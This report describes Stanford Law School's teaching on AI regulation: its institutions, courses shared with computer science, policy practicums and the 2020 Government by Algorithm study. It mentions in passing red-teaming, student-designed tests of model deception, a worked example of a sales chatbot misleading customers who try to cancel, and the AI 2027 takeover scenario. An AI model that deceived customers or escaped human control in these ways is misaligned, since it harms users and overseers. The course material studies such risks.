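# Stanford Law School courses and policy labs on AI regulation

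## How Stanford Law School organises its teaching on AI

Stanford Law School teaches the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. In lecture courses and seminars, students study and criticise the rules that governments and companies have made or proposed for AI. In policy practicums, also called policy labs, faculty supervise small teams of students who research a policy question for a client, usually a public body or non-profit organisation. The school has offered both since at least 2018–19.

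Most law students who take these courses are working towards a JD or an LLM. The JD (Doctor of Jurisprudence) is the standard degree for legal practice in the United States. The LLM is a one-year master's degree for people who already have a law degree. Students from other parts of the university also join many of the courses.

### The institutions and their directors

The Stanford Program in Law, Science and Technology (LST) groups the school's centres for technology law, though no single department runs the teaching on AI. LST's stated aim is to give every law student a chance to work on the questions that science and technology raise. Mark Lemley, a scholar of intellectual property, directs LST, according to Stanford Law School's *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, and Roland Vogl is its executive director.

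The newer Stanford Law AI Initiative acts as a hub for the school's AI research, teaching and dealings with industry and government. Its co-chairs are Nathaniel Persily, an expert on election law, and Julian Nyarko. The school has appointed Irene Liu, a former AI adviser to the California Senate, as executive director.

Two other bodies work directly with governments and outside organisations. The Law and Policy Lab runs the policy practicums, and its faculty director is Paul Brest, a former dean of the school. The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) helps local, state and federal agencies use data science and AI. Daniel Ho is its faculty director and Preeti Hehmeyer is its executive director (Stanford Law School, *Stanford RegLab Names Preeti Hehmeyer as Executive Director*).

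The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which is outside the law school, supports AI research across the university and supplies policymakers with research on AI governance. The computer scientist James Landay directs it. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), he and two colleagues explain why the institute is merging with the university's data science initiative. Ho and Nyarko, both senior fellows at HAI, link the institute to the law school's labs and courses.

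### LST coursework and the choices open to JD students

The Law, Science & Technology (LST) program has its own master of laws degree (LLM), which is open only to people whose first law degree comes from outside the United States, according to Stanford Law School's *LLM in Law, Science & Technology*. Applicants also normally need two years of professional legal experience. Students spend a nine-month academic year at Stanford and take 35 to 45 units. One unit is roughly an hour of class a week over a quarter, the school's name for a term. The general rules in Stanford Law School's *The Master of Laws (LLM) Degree* require at least 26 units from law courses and allow up to nine from elsewhere in the university.

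None of the four required courses is about AI. Two of them, Introduction to American Law and Professional Responsibility, are common to all the school's LLM programmes. The other two are the autumn and spring halves of the LST Colloquium, worth two units each. The autumn half covers internet law and intellectual property, including privacy, free speech, copyright and patents. Stanford Law School's *Law, Science, and Technology Colloquium* mentions AI only as a possible topic for the spring, alongside subjects such as telecommunications and "dark patterns" (interface designs that manipulate users). Students also write a capstone paper on a subject of their choice, which can be AI.

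LST students have far more room for AI in their electives. If the two common courses count for three units each, as they do in another of the school's LLM programmes, the LST requirements come to ten units and leave at least 25 for electives. A student can therefore spend much of the year on AI or almost none of it. The school sends LST students a list of recommended courses before they enrol. The LLM programme with a published place for AI governance is the one in International Economic Law, Business and Policy, whose students must take four courses from a set list that includes "Governing Artificial Intelligence".

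JD students choose from much the same AI courses, except that the colloquium is closed to them. Compulsory subjects fill most of their first year, though the school also runs small first-year discussion groups, and past topics include robot ethics and "Democracy and Algorithmic Governance". (Algorithmic governance means the use of algorithms by public bodies to make or support decisions, together with the rules that bind that use.)

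### How a policy practicum works

The Law and Policy Lab began in the 2013–14 academic year. Stanford Law School's *A Matter of Policy* reports that by the lab's tenth anniversary it had taken on more than 200 projects, and more than 800 students had completed one, about two-thirds of them from the law school. Brest argued for the lab on the grounds that lawyers learn to reason by analogy from precedent, but policy work depends on evidence about how people respond to a rule, which law schools seldom teach students to gather or judge.

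A practicum usually starts with a professor who has a problem in mind. Any faculty member may teach one, according to Stanford Law School's *FAQ's for Faculty and Students*, an undated guide that refers readers to the 2016–17 faculty handbook. An outside expert may co-teach, but only if a faculty member takes a substantial and direct part. The professor first discusses the idea with the director of the Law and Policy Lab, who must approve it along with the associate dean for curriculum. The registrar then lists the practicum like any other course.

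Most practicums have a client, although one is not required. The professor, the client and the students agree on what the team will deliver, and this agreement has usually been verbal. The university's principle of openness in research applies, so a client cannot expect to keep the findings private, though it can sometimes negotiate a delay before publication. Companies may be clients only in "highly exceptional circumstances". Facebook was evidently one such exception in 2019, when Persily, Brest, Ho and the political scientist Rob Reich taught a lab to inform the design of the company's oversight board.

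Students then need the professor's consent to enrol, which lets the professor build a team with the right mix of skills, such as lawyers alongside programmers or medical students. Second- and third-year JD students may apply, as may first-years in their third quarter, LLM students, graduate students from other departments and occasionally undergraduates. Teams typically have one to ten members. The consent application form was still in use for Stanford Law School's *AI For Legal Help (809E) 2024-25*.

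Before or during the research, every student attends a three-hour class on the basics of policy analysis, including how to define a policy problem, assess evidence and judge which inferences it allows. Optional modules teach skills such as survey methods and policy writing. The team then meets weekly or as the work requires, and often splits into smaller groups. Depending on the question, it may interview people affected by a policy, conduct surveys, compare case studies or analyse large datasets. Most teams finish with a report, a memorandum, draft legislation or a briefing for the client, and a few have built databases or online tools.

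A lab on postal voting, which had nothing to do with AI, shows the whole sequence from student idea to policy recommendations. In 2019 students took the idea to Persily, who agreed to teach it. A team of 15 studied how California checked the signatures on postal ballots, interviewed dozens of election officials and gave its recommendations to state policymakers. California issued its first statewide standards for those checks shortly before the 2020 election. The school credits the team's report with a key role, but it is assessing its own programme.

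Students usually earn two or three units a quarter from a practicum. Normally, at most eight units from practicums and individual research projects combined count towards graduation, so a student can spend at most three or four quarters on this work. Some practicums also count towards the JD's requirements for research writing or practical training.

A lecture course or seminar requires less commitment and carries less risk than a practicum. The teacher sets the readings and topics in advance, an exam or paper determines much of the grade, and nobody outside the classroom depends on the result. A practicum grade can also reflect teamwork, punctuality and professionalism, because a client is waiting for the product.

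The difference between a practicum and a legal clinic matters more for work on regulation. Stanford's clinics operate as small full-time law firms. Their students represent clients and argue for them, and legal privilege protects what they write. A practicum team normally gives impartial analysis, which is public by default. If the team finds its client's plan unworkable, it can say so, and the public can usually read that finding. Clinics are generally closed to LLM students, so a practicum is their more realistic way to work for a real client.

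### The offerings from 2018–19 to 2026–27

Stanford Law School's public list of AI courses and practicums starts in 2018–19, with only three entries for that year. One is Jerry Kaplan's course on the social and economic impact of AI. The other two are practicums, "The Future of Algorithms" and a study of AI in federal agencies that Ho taught with David Freeman Engstrom and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California.

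That list omits Cuéllar's own course, "Regulating Artificial Intelligence". The September 2025 catalogue, Stanford University's *Law School Department*, gives the course's title and number, LAW 4039, but no teacher or year. Kaplan's course is LAW 4043, and the newest technology courses have the highest numbers, so Cuéllar's probably dates from 2018–19 or earlier. The catalogue also has other titles that the list lacks, including "AI and Rule of Law: A Global Perspective" and "Antidiscrimination Law and Algorithmic Bias". A year with no courses on the list is therefore weak evidence that nobody taught the subject that year.

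With that caution, the list shows that teaching on AI started slowly. The main course, "Governing Artificial Intelligence" (LAW 4052), is shared with computer science. It first appears in spring 2021 and then not again until spring 2025. Practicums filled part of the gap. One in 2020–21 worked on a national research cloud, and another in 2021–22 on contracts that computers can process. In Persily's 2022–23 practicum, *Governance and Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, three student teams wrote reports on blockchain, extended reality and generative AI for the McCourt Institute. A practicum on AI for legal help followed in 2023–24.

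The big increase came in 2025–26, when the school offered at least nine AI courses and practicums. New practicums covered federal criminal justice and outer space, RegLab's practicum ran all year, and the school added several seminars. "Governing Artificial Intelligence" returns in 2026–27, along with "Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change" (LAW 4047), another course that draws in computer scientists. Cuéllar may also return to the subject. Stanford University (2026) announced in January that the former justice would rejoin the law faculty that summer, but the 2026–27 list has no AI course under Cuéllar's name.

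### Courses on regulating AI and courses on using it

Teaching about AI regulation has grown less than the number of AI courses, because several of the new courses train lawyers to use AI in their own work. Three recent law school courses outside the computer science partnership deal directly with rules for AI, and each is worth two units.

Stanford Law School listed the seminar *AI & National Security* for spring 2026. It covers US policy on the use and regulation of AI, state-sponsored disinformation and cyber operations, preparation for catastrophic risks, and competition between the United States and China over data, computing power and energy. Its teacher, Alex Iftimie, is deputy general counsel at OpenAI and a former national security official at the Department of Justice. His position at a company that AI regulation would bind gives students unusually current knowledge, but it is also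 a reason to include other perspectives. The seminar brings in guests from government, civil society and industry.

Florence G'sell's *Is the Brussels Effect Real?*, from the same spring, looks at regulation from Europe. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of European Union rules to become global standards, because other governments copy them or because companies find it simpler to follow one strict set of rules everywhere. The course asks whether this is happening with AI or whether countries are going separate ways. It compares the EU with the United States, South America and Asia on three kinds of law:

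- data protection, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as it applies to AI systems;
- the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers and users of AI before any harm occurs;
- liability after harm has occurred, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

The course is due to run again in spring 2027 under its International Policy number, according to Stanford University's *Florence G'Sell*.

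*AI Product & Policy Counseling*, new in winter 2027, covers the rules companies write for themselves. Sarah Shirazyan and Allen Weiner will have students act as in-house counsel and decide what a company should restrict, what it should approve and which safeguards it should build. The exercises cover questions such as how chatbots should treat minors, when personalisation becomes manipulation and how much authority to give an AI agent. Guest speakers come from leading AI companies. The course is the most practical of the three, and first-year JD students may apply.

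All three are small. They have 20, 21 and 20 places, or 61 across two academic years.

The courses on using AI are shorter, at one unit each. Christopher Kercher first taught *A Litigator's Guide to AI* in spring 2026, and the school listed it again for that autumn. Students learn how large language models work, then build their own AI workflows for developing and analysing a case, without writing code. In Joseph Bankman and Colleen Honigsberg's *Building an AI Toolkit for Audit and Tax*, students use AI tools to complete realistic tasks in three simulations, on personal income tax, corporate income tax and an audit.

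Much of this practical training happens outside courses with AI in the title. According to Stanford Law School's *The AI Curriculum*, first-year students begin legal writing without AI, then use it in the spring to spot legal issues, summarise documents and draft emails in a simulated summer job. In part of Lemley's final exam in intellectual property law, students grade AI-generated answers to a set of questions.

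## Courses taught jointly with computer science

Two Stanford courses on governing AI enroll both law and computer science students. "Governing Artificial Intelligence: Law, Policy, and Institutions" (LAW 4052/CS 283) surveys the whole field and has no technical prerequisite. "Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change" (CS 182, and in some years LAW 4047) covers fewer technologies and requires students to write code.

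### "Governing Artificial Intelligence" since 2021

Cuéllar and Engstrom taught the first listed version in spring 2021 with Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Persily, G'sell and Elizabeth Kelly taught the course in spring 2025. Kelly is a former director of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that worked with developers on testing their models. The 2025 version was a fairly ordinary law school survey. According to Stanford Law School's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, it was worth two units, was shared only with the International Policy programme, and had a research paper of about 25 pages as its main requirement.

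The partnership with computer science in its current form dates from autumn 2025. The course grew to three units, and five other departments and programmes shared it. Three new teachers joined Persily: Reich; Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who runs a lab on trustworthy AI; and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science. Reich had just spent a year advising the AI Safety Institute, according to that term's syllabus, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025). Reuel had been a vice-chair for the EU's first code of practice on general-purpose AI, which tells developers how to comply with the AI Act.

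Students read the code that Reuel worked on, along with work by all four teachers. This helps anyone who wants to know how such documents are produced, but a student who finds the code weak has to argue the point with someone who helped write it.

Stanford Law School lists the same four teachers for autumn 2026, but no syllabus for that term appears to be public, so it is unclear what they changed. They probably changed something, since they were revising the 2025 syllabus during the term. It is dated 19 September but includes a newspaper article from 12 November. The university catalogue may also mislead computer science students, because its entry for CS 283, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, still describes the older course with the single research paper.

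### What the 2025 course covered

The syllabus has 20 lectures over ten weeks. Students learn the technical foundations in the second week, including how training adjusts a neural network and how developers modify a finished model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of data). The next class covers fairness. Students compare mathematical definitions such as demographic parity (each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate) and equalised odds (error rates are the same for each group), and examine where these definitions differ from discrimination law.

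The lecture on EU law covers the AI Act's risk categories and the code of practice. One of its readings argues that the EU lacks the capacity to enforce its own rules. The US has no comparable statute, so the US lecture, with Kelly as guest, covers President Biden's executive order on AI, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and two California bills: SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and its successor, SB 53.

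Much of the American debate concerns compute thresholds, which impose legal duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Students read Sara Hooker, who argues that computing power is a poor guide to risk, alongside Lennart Heim, who defends thresholds. Their positions are closer than they look, because Heim treats a threshold as a first filter that regulators can use to choose which models to examine more closely, and a filter can be useful even if it measures risk badly. Later classes cover the physical side of computing power through data centres, energy use, export controls on chips and proposals to build enforcement into the chips themselves.

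The seventh week is about how companies regulate themselves. Students study Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, alongside sceptical work on whether such frameworks achieve much. They also read about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A class two days later covers evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or how it behaves. The ninth week's lecture on AI agents covers who should be responsible for systems that use tools, pursue goals and interact with one another.

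Other classes cover elections, privacy, copyright, labour markets, AI companions and regulation in China, India, Africa and Southeast Asia. This is a lot for one term, and the class on jobs and competition alone lists more than 270 pages of reading. Few students can have read all of that closely before the Wednesday afternoon class, so the course is better suited to surveying the field than to studying any one part in depth.

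### Different work for law students

Law students write a research paper of at least 25 pages for their grade, on any topic within the course. They must also contribute to a group policy memo, which Persily marks pass or fail. Students who skip the memo or miss more than two lectures cannot receive Honors.

Everyone else does three assignments, each worth 30% of the grade, and attendance counts for the other 10%. The assignments are a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words, the group policy memo, and a "technical governance lab" in which students design a test for an AI system. Law students do not have to do the lab, which is a pity because lawyers are the people most likely to write such tests into statutes and contracts, and writing a long research paper will not show them how easily a test can give misleading results.

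Students may use ChatGPT, Claude or similar AI tools for any assignment if they disclose how in a separate document. They receive a failing grade if their submitted work contains any hallucination, meaning a source or fact that an AI tool made up.

The law school's default policy is much stricter about use. Under *Use of Generative AI Technology*, students in a course without its own policy may not use AI to draft or revise submitted work, or even to tidy citations, unless they tell the instructor first and get written permission. Persily and colleagues let students choose their method and penalize them for bad results. Their rule works a little like strict liability, under which a defendant is liable for harm however careful they were. It is easy to apply to an invented case citation but harder to apply to a wrong summary of a real case, since a student could have made that mistake without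 AI.

### Working through the technical governance lab

Students in the lab pick a capability of a large AI model, such as deception or persuasion, and identify a risk that matters for policy. They then criticise the existing tests for that risk and propose a better one, including its prompts, its measure of success and its place in regulation. They write a report of 8–15 pages, depending on group size. Students can earn bonus credit by trying the test on real models, but those who don't can finish the lab without seeing how noisy the results can be.

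Suppose, for example, a regulator worries that sales chatbots mislead customers who try to cancel a subscription. Existing tests of truthfulness mostly ask factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, where a misleading answer would not help keep a subscriber. Some of the questions may also have leaked into the training data, so a good score could reflect memorized answers.

The students write 200 new prompts in which a customer asks to cancel and the chatbot's instructions reward it for keeping the sale. A reply fails if it misstates the customer's rights. Two people grade each reply without knowing which model wrote it. Finally, the students connect the test to a rule that no company may use a chatbot for sales if it fails more than 15% of the time.

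One model fails 24 of the 200 prompts, or 12%. Another fails 36, or 18%. The rule allows the first and bans the second. But 200 prompts are only a sample of everything that customers might type, and a different 200 would have given different results. If the failures on the two tests are independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary from sample to sample, is

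$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{200}} \approx 0.036$$

or about 3.6 percentage points. The observed gap is 6 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 13. If both models really failed 15% of the time, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten.

The legal threshold compares each model with a fixed line of 15%, but the 95% intervals for both models contain that value (about 7.5% to 16.5% for the first and about 12.7% to 23.3% for the second). The rule has therefore banned one product and allowed the other on evidence that cannot reliably show which side of the line either is on.

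More prompts would help. If the failure rates held steady, both intervals would clear the line at a little over 630 prompts per model. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their results on each one can also reduce the error on the gap between them, but it doesn't help when comparing a model with a fixed threshold.

The regulator could instead account for the uncertainty in the rule, for example by requiring the whole interval to fall below 15%. Both models would then fail, and companies would have a reason to pay for larger tests. If the regulator had to prove that a model was above 15%, both would pass. Whether a small sample should count against the company or the regulator is as much a legal question as a statistical one.

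Much of the course's evaluation lecture covers tests that measure the wrong thing, a problem that a larger sample cannot fix. Topics include the lack of shared standards for building tests and doubts about whether a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure.

### "Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change"

This course approaches regulation from the engineer's side. Reich and Sahami (2026), in *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, the syllabus for winter 2026, trace it to the ethics teaching that Stanford's computer science department began in the 1980s. Mehran Sahami chairs the department and spent a decade in the technology industry. The course has four modules, and in their opening slides Reich and Sahami match each one with a value, a technical approach and a policy response:

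| Module | Value | Technical approach | Policy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk assessment | Fairness | Algorithmic fairness | Due process |
| Facial recognition | Privacy | Differential privacy (adding noise to data to hide individuals) | California Consumer Privacy Act |
| Social media | Speech | Content moderation | Reform of the Communications Decency Act |
| Generative AI | Openness | Benchmarking | California's SB 1047 |

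Two coding assignments make up 20% of the grade. *Analyzing Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Sahami, 2026) describes the first and larger one. Students imagine working for a company whose software predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Judges will consider these predictions when they decide on bail. The data come from Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica journalists examined a similar commercial tool called COMPAS.

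The model that students receive ignores race, gender and age. They train it and compare its results for Black and white defendants. Then they add the missing traits, retrain the model and decide whether it has become more or less fair. Their answers must use at least three of four ideas:

- anti-classification, which forbids the model to use protected traits;
- classification parity, which requires equal error rates across groups;
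- calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in every group;
- disparate impact, which looks at whether one group fares worse in practice.

These ideas conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan prove, in a paper on both courses' reading lists, that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated and also have balanced errors when groups reoffend at different rates. In the last question, worth 18 of the 40 points, students therefore change the model however they like and defend their choice in a memo of about 500 words to the company's chief technology officer. A regulator who demands a "fair" algorithm without defining the word leaves the company to choose the definition.

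The second coding assignment is a simulation of a social network, which Reich and Sahami link to the debate over filter bubbles. Students also write a philosophy essay, a group policy memo and a final reflection.

Stanford's *Anthropic, AI, and the US Department of War* (2026) assigned students a memo advising Anthropic's leadership while the company's dispute with the Pentagon was still going on. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract, label the company a supply-chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Each student had to interview three people with relevant knowledge, so a team of four conducted 12 interviews for a memo of at most 3,000 words. The Pentagon later imposed the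 supply-chain label, and a federal appeals court upheld it 2–1 in September 2026, The Next Web reported.

The rules on AI use varied by assignment. For the memo, students could use AI freely if they listed every prompt they had written. For the essay, they could use it to explore ideas or review a draft, but Stanford's *Philosophy Essay Assignment* (2026) warned that using it to produce text would undermine the learning and could count as cheating.

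Law students have only occasionally been able to take *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change* under a law school number. Stanford Law School listed it as LAW 4047, worth four units, in winter 2025. The winter 2026 syllabus has no law number among its cross-listings, but the number returns in winter 2027, when Daniel Ho joins Reich and Sahami in teaching the course. Because Ho works with government agencies through RegLab, the course could cover more about how public bodies use algorithms, though the three have not yet published a syllabus. Law students will need to check the prerequisite, which in 2025 was CS106A, an introductory programming course.

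### Catastrophic risk and alignment

"Governing Artificial Intelligence" opens with the dispute over how dangerous AI might become. For the first class, students read "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. The teachers pair it with "AI as Normal Technology", in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Governments would need controls in place before a jump as sudden as the one in "AI 2027". A slower spread would give courts and agencies time to adapt existing rules as harms appear, and drastic controls could then do more damage than they prevent.

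The course returns to the question in its final lecture, the only one with existential risk in its title. Law students are not expected to attend the last two classes, which fall in the law school's reading period. The second-to-last class, on antitrust and defamation, mostly reuses earlier readings. Law students encounter the argument over catastrophe before any of the technical lectures, and may not return to it afterward. This looks like an accident of the timetable, and the teachers could fix it by moving the final lecture a week or two earlier.

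The course has no lecture dedicated to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but it covers parts of the subject elsewhere. Students read about training models on human preferences, and in the week on company policies they read two papers on why safety training often fails. The lab offers deception as a possible topic, but law students are exempt from the lab.

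"Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change" has less on either subject. Its generative AI module is mainly about openness, work, security and regulation, and some of the policy reading was out of date by March 2026. The optional list still included SB 1047 and Biden's executive order, which President Trump had revoked. In their slides on policy choices, Reich and Sahami discuss red-teaming, the EU AI Act, a new federal agency and a tax on automation, and they ask whether society is waiting for an AI catastrophe. Their slides for the final class focus on personal responsibility and social effects and don't cover alignment or existential risk.

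The policy slides also argue that regulation normally trails new technology by decades, citing aviation, where the Wright brothers flew in 1903 and the Federal Aviation Administration began in 1958. This example overstates the delay, since Congress passed a law regulating civil aviation in 1926. A student who accepts the 55-year gap could overestimate how inevitable slow AI regulation is.

For students who want to study alignment itself, a computer science course on AI safety is a better option than either of these courses. Its autumn schedule included lectures on reward functions, alignment and how to encode human preferences (Stanford, 2025).

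### Evidence on what students learn

The public materials for the two courses describe aims and grading but include no results. Persily and colleagues list seven learning objectives, including the ability to work on problems such as designing meaningful evaluations, but do not report how many students meet them.

The closest thing to evidence is a test of AI that the ethics course's staff ran before setting the philosophy essay in February 2026. They gave the essay questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and judged that the results would earn "a low B". The handout omits how many essays they graded and whether the graders knew that AI had written them, and developers have since released stronger models. The staff meant the result as a warning to students, but it is also a problem for the teachers, because a low B is a pass and a passing essay is therefore weak evidence that its author learned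 anything.

The teachers could easily run a better check by giving students the same flawed AI evaluation in the first and last weeks and counting how many faults the students find each time.

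## Daniel Ho's practicums on AI and government

Three of Daniel Ho's practicums deal with AI and government. The first surveyed how federal agencies were using AI in 2019, and the second designed a way to give academic researchers computing power and government data. In the third, which is still running, students join RegLab's projects with public agencies.

### "Administering by Algorithm"

In early 2019, no one had a reliable measure of how much AI the US government used. Ho, Engstrom and Cuéllar taught a practicum to produce one for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures. According to Stanford Law School's *Administering by Algorithm*, each student team took a group of agencies. The teams were to document the agencies' use of AI and examine how well it fitted administrative law, the rules that govern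 how agencies make decisions.

The class was much larger than a normal practicum. In *Government by Algorithm*, the resulting report, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) thank 28 students from Stanford and New York University and credit some of them as chapter authors. Searches for the survey continued after the term, until August 2019, and a core group of research assistants helped assemble the material.

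The team started with ACUS's list of about 300 agencies and removed military and intelligence bodies and agencies with fewer than 400 employees, which left 142. It found searching the web agency by agency more reliable than sending officials a questionnaire, so it relied mainly on public sources such as agency websites, press releases and congressional testimony. The team counted any machine-learning tool that an agency was planning, testing or using for its core work. This method misses tools that agencies did not disclose and includes some that may never have worked.

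The team found 157 uses at 64 agencies, 45% of those it canvassed. Only 53 were fully deployed. Agency staff had built 84 of them (53%), which surprised the team because most academic writing on the subject had focused on private contractors.

Computer scientists on the team also rated the tools' sophistication. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, counted as low and deep learning as high. They rated only 12% of the tools as high, but they could not rate 61% because agencies had published too little detail. Of the tools they could rate, 31% were high.

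The ten agencies at the top of the report's table are 7% of the 142 agencies and account for 77 of the 157 uses, or about half. Engstrom and colleagues, however, write that about 7% of agencies accounted for 70% of all uses. Grouping smaller agencies under their parent departments gives a figure close to 70%, so they probably mixed two ways of counting.

### The Social Security case study

Seven case studies, based on interviews with officials, make up the middle of the report. Ho and a student, Derin McLeod, wrote the one on the Social Security Administration, which received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016. Almost 700,000 reached the hearings stage, where an administrative law judge (an agency official who decides cases much as a court does) looks at the claim afresh. The result depended heavily on the judge, with some granting benefits in over 90% of their cases and others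 in under 10%. Courts had ruled that some of the agency's earlier attempts to narrow this gap violated the judges' legal independence.

Kurt Glaze, an agency attorney who became a programmer, built a tool called Insight. It reads a judge's draft decision, extracts the main findings and checks them for more than 30 possible errors. If a draft finds that a claimant can lift only light objects but can do a job whose official description involves heavy lifting, Insight flags the conflict and the judge decides what to do about it. Such a flag can mislead even when it is correct, because the government last updated those job descriptions in the late 1990s.

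Glaze included a flag only if it was right more than 80% of the time. When the agency's inspector general surveyed users, 80% found the flags accurate but only 30% said Insight helped them process cases faster. The inspector general recommended that the agency start measuring whether the tool was achieving its goals.

The legal problem with Insight is who actually decides a claim. Insight never recommends granting or refusing one, so the judge formally remains independent. But a judge with a heavy caseload may start relying on the flags and stop looking for errors Insight doesn't flag, which would shift some of the judge's authority to the programmer who chose the flags.

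An agency can usually reorganise its own work without consulting anyone, but if a software tool in effect changes who qualifies for benefits, the agency may have to publish the change as a proposed rule and invite comments. Some courts have ruled against state governments on this ground. Insight would probably survive such a challenge as long as judges can ignore it. A second Social Security tool, which picks out strong claims for fast treatment, is harder to defend because it screens claims partly by the date the disability began, a criterion that Engstrom and colleagues could not find spelled out in the statute or regulations.

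When the team studied Insight, hearing offices had to run it on decisions that fully granted benefits but could choose whether to run it on refusals. This may be justified, since claimants can appeal a refusal and have no reason to appeal a full grant. Still, offices were more likely to run Insight on a decision that erred in the claimant's favour than on one that erred against them.

The report's most useful proposal for problems like these is prospective benchmarking. An agency has people decide a random sample of cases without the tool, then compares the results with the rest. For Insight, judges could write a few hundred randomly chosen decisions without seeing any flags, and reviewers could count the errors in both groups. The comparison would show whether the tool helps, and repeating it every year could reveal whether judges had become careless. In November 2026, Ho, Danielle Sutton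 and Vera Lummis published *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration*, a brief on how agencies can test AI tools in high-stakes services.

### What followed from the report

ACUS adopted a ten-page statement on agencies' use of AI in December 2020. The committee that drafted it drew on two commissioned reports, the Stanford one and another by Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania, according to The Regulatory Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies* (2021). ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the statement's topics, which include transparency, harmful bias, procurement and decisional authority. The statement identifies issues for agencies to consider but imposes no requirements.

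In an interview with Stanford Law School, Engstrom said that the report reached the desk of almost every agency head and laid the foundation for a conversation that led to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He is an author of the report, however, and many other people were pressing for such an order. Scholars received the report warmly. A reviewer for Jotwell found too much to praise in a short post, though Jotwell exists to recommend work that its reviewers like.

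Federal agencies now publish inventories of their AI uses, which an executive order required in late 2020 and Congress later wrote into law. No source shows that the Stanford report led to these inventories, but they have made its numbers out of date. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

| | Stanford survey, 2019 | Federal inventory, 2025 |
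|---|---|---|
| AI uses found | 157 | 3,611 |
| Who did the counting | Researchers, mainly from public sources | The agencies themselves |
| Agencies with at least one use | 64 of 142, counting many sub-agencies separately | 41 or 56, depending on the source |
| Still planned or being tested | About two-thirds | Nearly 60% of those with data |
| Who built the tools | 53% in-house | About 63% involved contractors, among those with data |

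The use of AI has clearly grown, but not necessarily 23-fold. NASA went from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came mostly from a change in what the agency reported (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Estimates of growth from 2024 to 2025 also differ. GovExec puts it at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024.

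The apparent shift to contractors is also uncertain, since most entries for 2025 don't list the developer. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the tools in full use but about half of those still in preparation. Agencies may be building more tools themselves, or they may be struggling to turn their own prototypes into working systems.

The numbers have changed since 2019, but agencies' documentation of their AI tools is still poor. The inventory lists 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that AI is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact tools in use lacked some required information about how the agency was managing the risks. A student team repeating the 2019 exercise today would have far more tools to examine but often still couldn't judge them from the public record.

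### "Creating a National Research Cloud"

In 2020–21, Ho and the privacy researcher Jennifer King taught a practicum on how the government could help universities keep doing serious AI research. Academics lacked the computing power and large datasets that companies had. According to Stanford Law School's *Creating a National Research Cloud (Law 807Z)*, students spent two terms interviewing technology companies, public officials and academics and studying similar federal programmes.

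The client was Stanford's own HAI, which had called for a national research cloud in 2020. The students therefore worked on how to build one, not on whether the country needed it. Stanford's researchers would be able to use the cloud.

Ho, King and colleagues published the result in October 2021 as *Building a National AI Research Resource*. They proposed that the government start quickly by paying for academics to use commercial cloud services, expanding an existing National Science Foundation programme. Meanwhile, it would test publicly owned computers, which would take longer to set up but can cost less over time if researchers use them heavily.

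The blueprint proposed tiers of access to government data. Researchers could use low-risk data by default but would have to apply separately for anything sensitive. Weather records, for example, might be in the lowest tier and individual health records in one of the highest.

The main legal obstacle is the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's records without consent. The Act has an exception for statistical research, but only if the records do not identify anyone when the researcher receives them. That condition is easier to meet with a table of averages than with machine learning data, where detailed individual records are often the most valuable and also the easiest to trace back to a person. Combining records from several agencies makes the problem worse, because the Act was partly meant to prevent the government from building one central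 file on each citizen, and a shared research cloud could start to resemble one.

The authors preferred to have a federally funded research and development centre run the cloud at first. An agency funds such a centre, but an outside organisation, often a university or non-profit, operates it. The centre can usually hire technical staff more easily than the agency can. A public–private partnership could take over later.

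The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, opposed the plan together with the research institute Data & Society. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), they argued that a research cloud would probably run on infrastructure from the few companies that already dominated the field, so public money would strengthen those companies in the name of widening access. They also objected to opening more government data about people to AI research.

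The blueprint's publicly owned machines are a partial answer to the first objection, and a good one if the government builds enough of them. But commercial credits are quicker to arrange and easier to fund one year at a time, so a programme that starts with both could easily shift towards the credits. The access tiers only partly answer the objection about data. They limit who can see sensitive records, but they don't settle whether details people gave to claim a benefit should be used for AI research at all.

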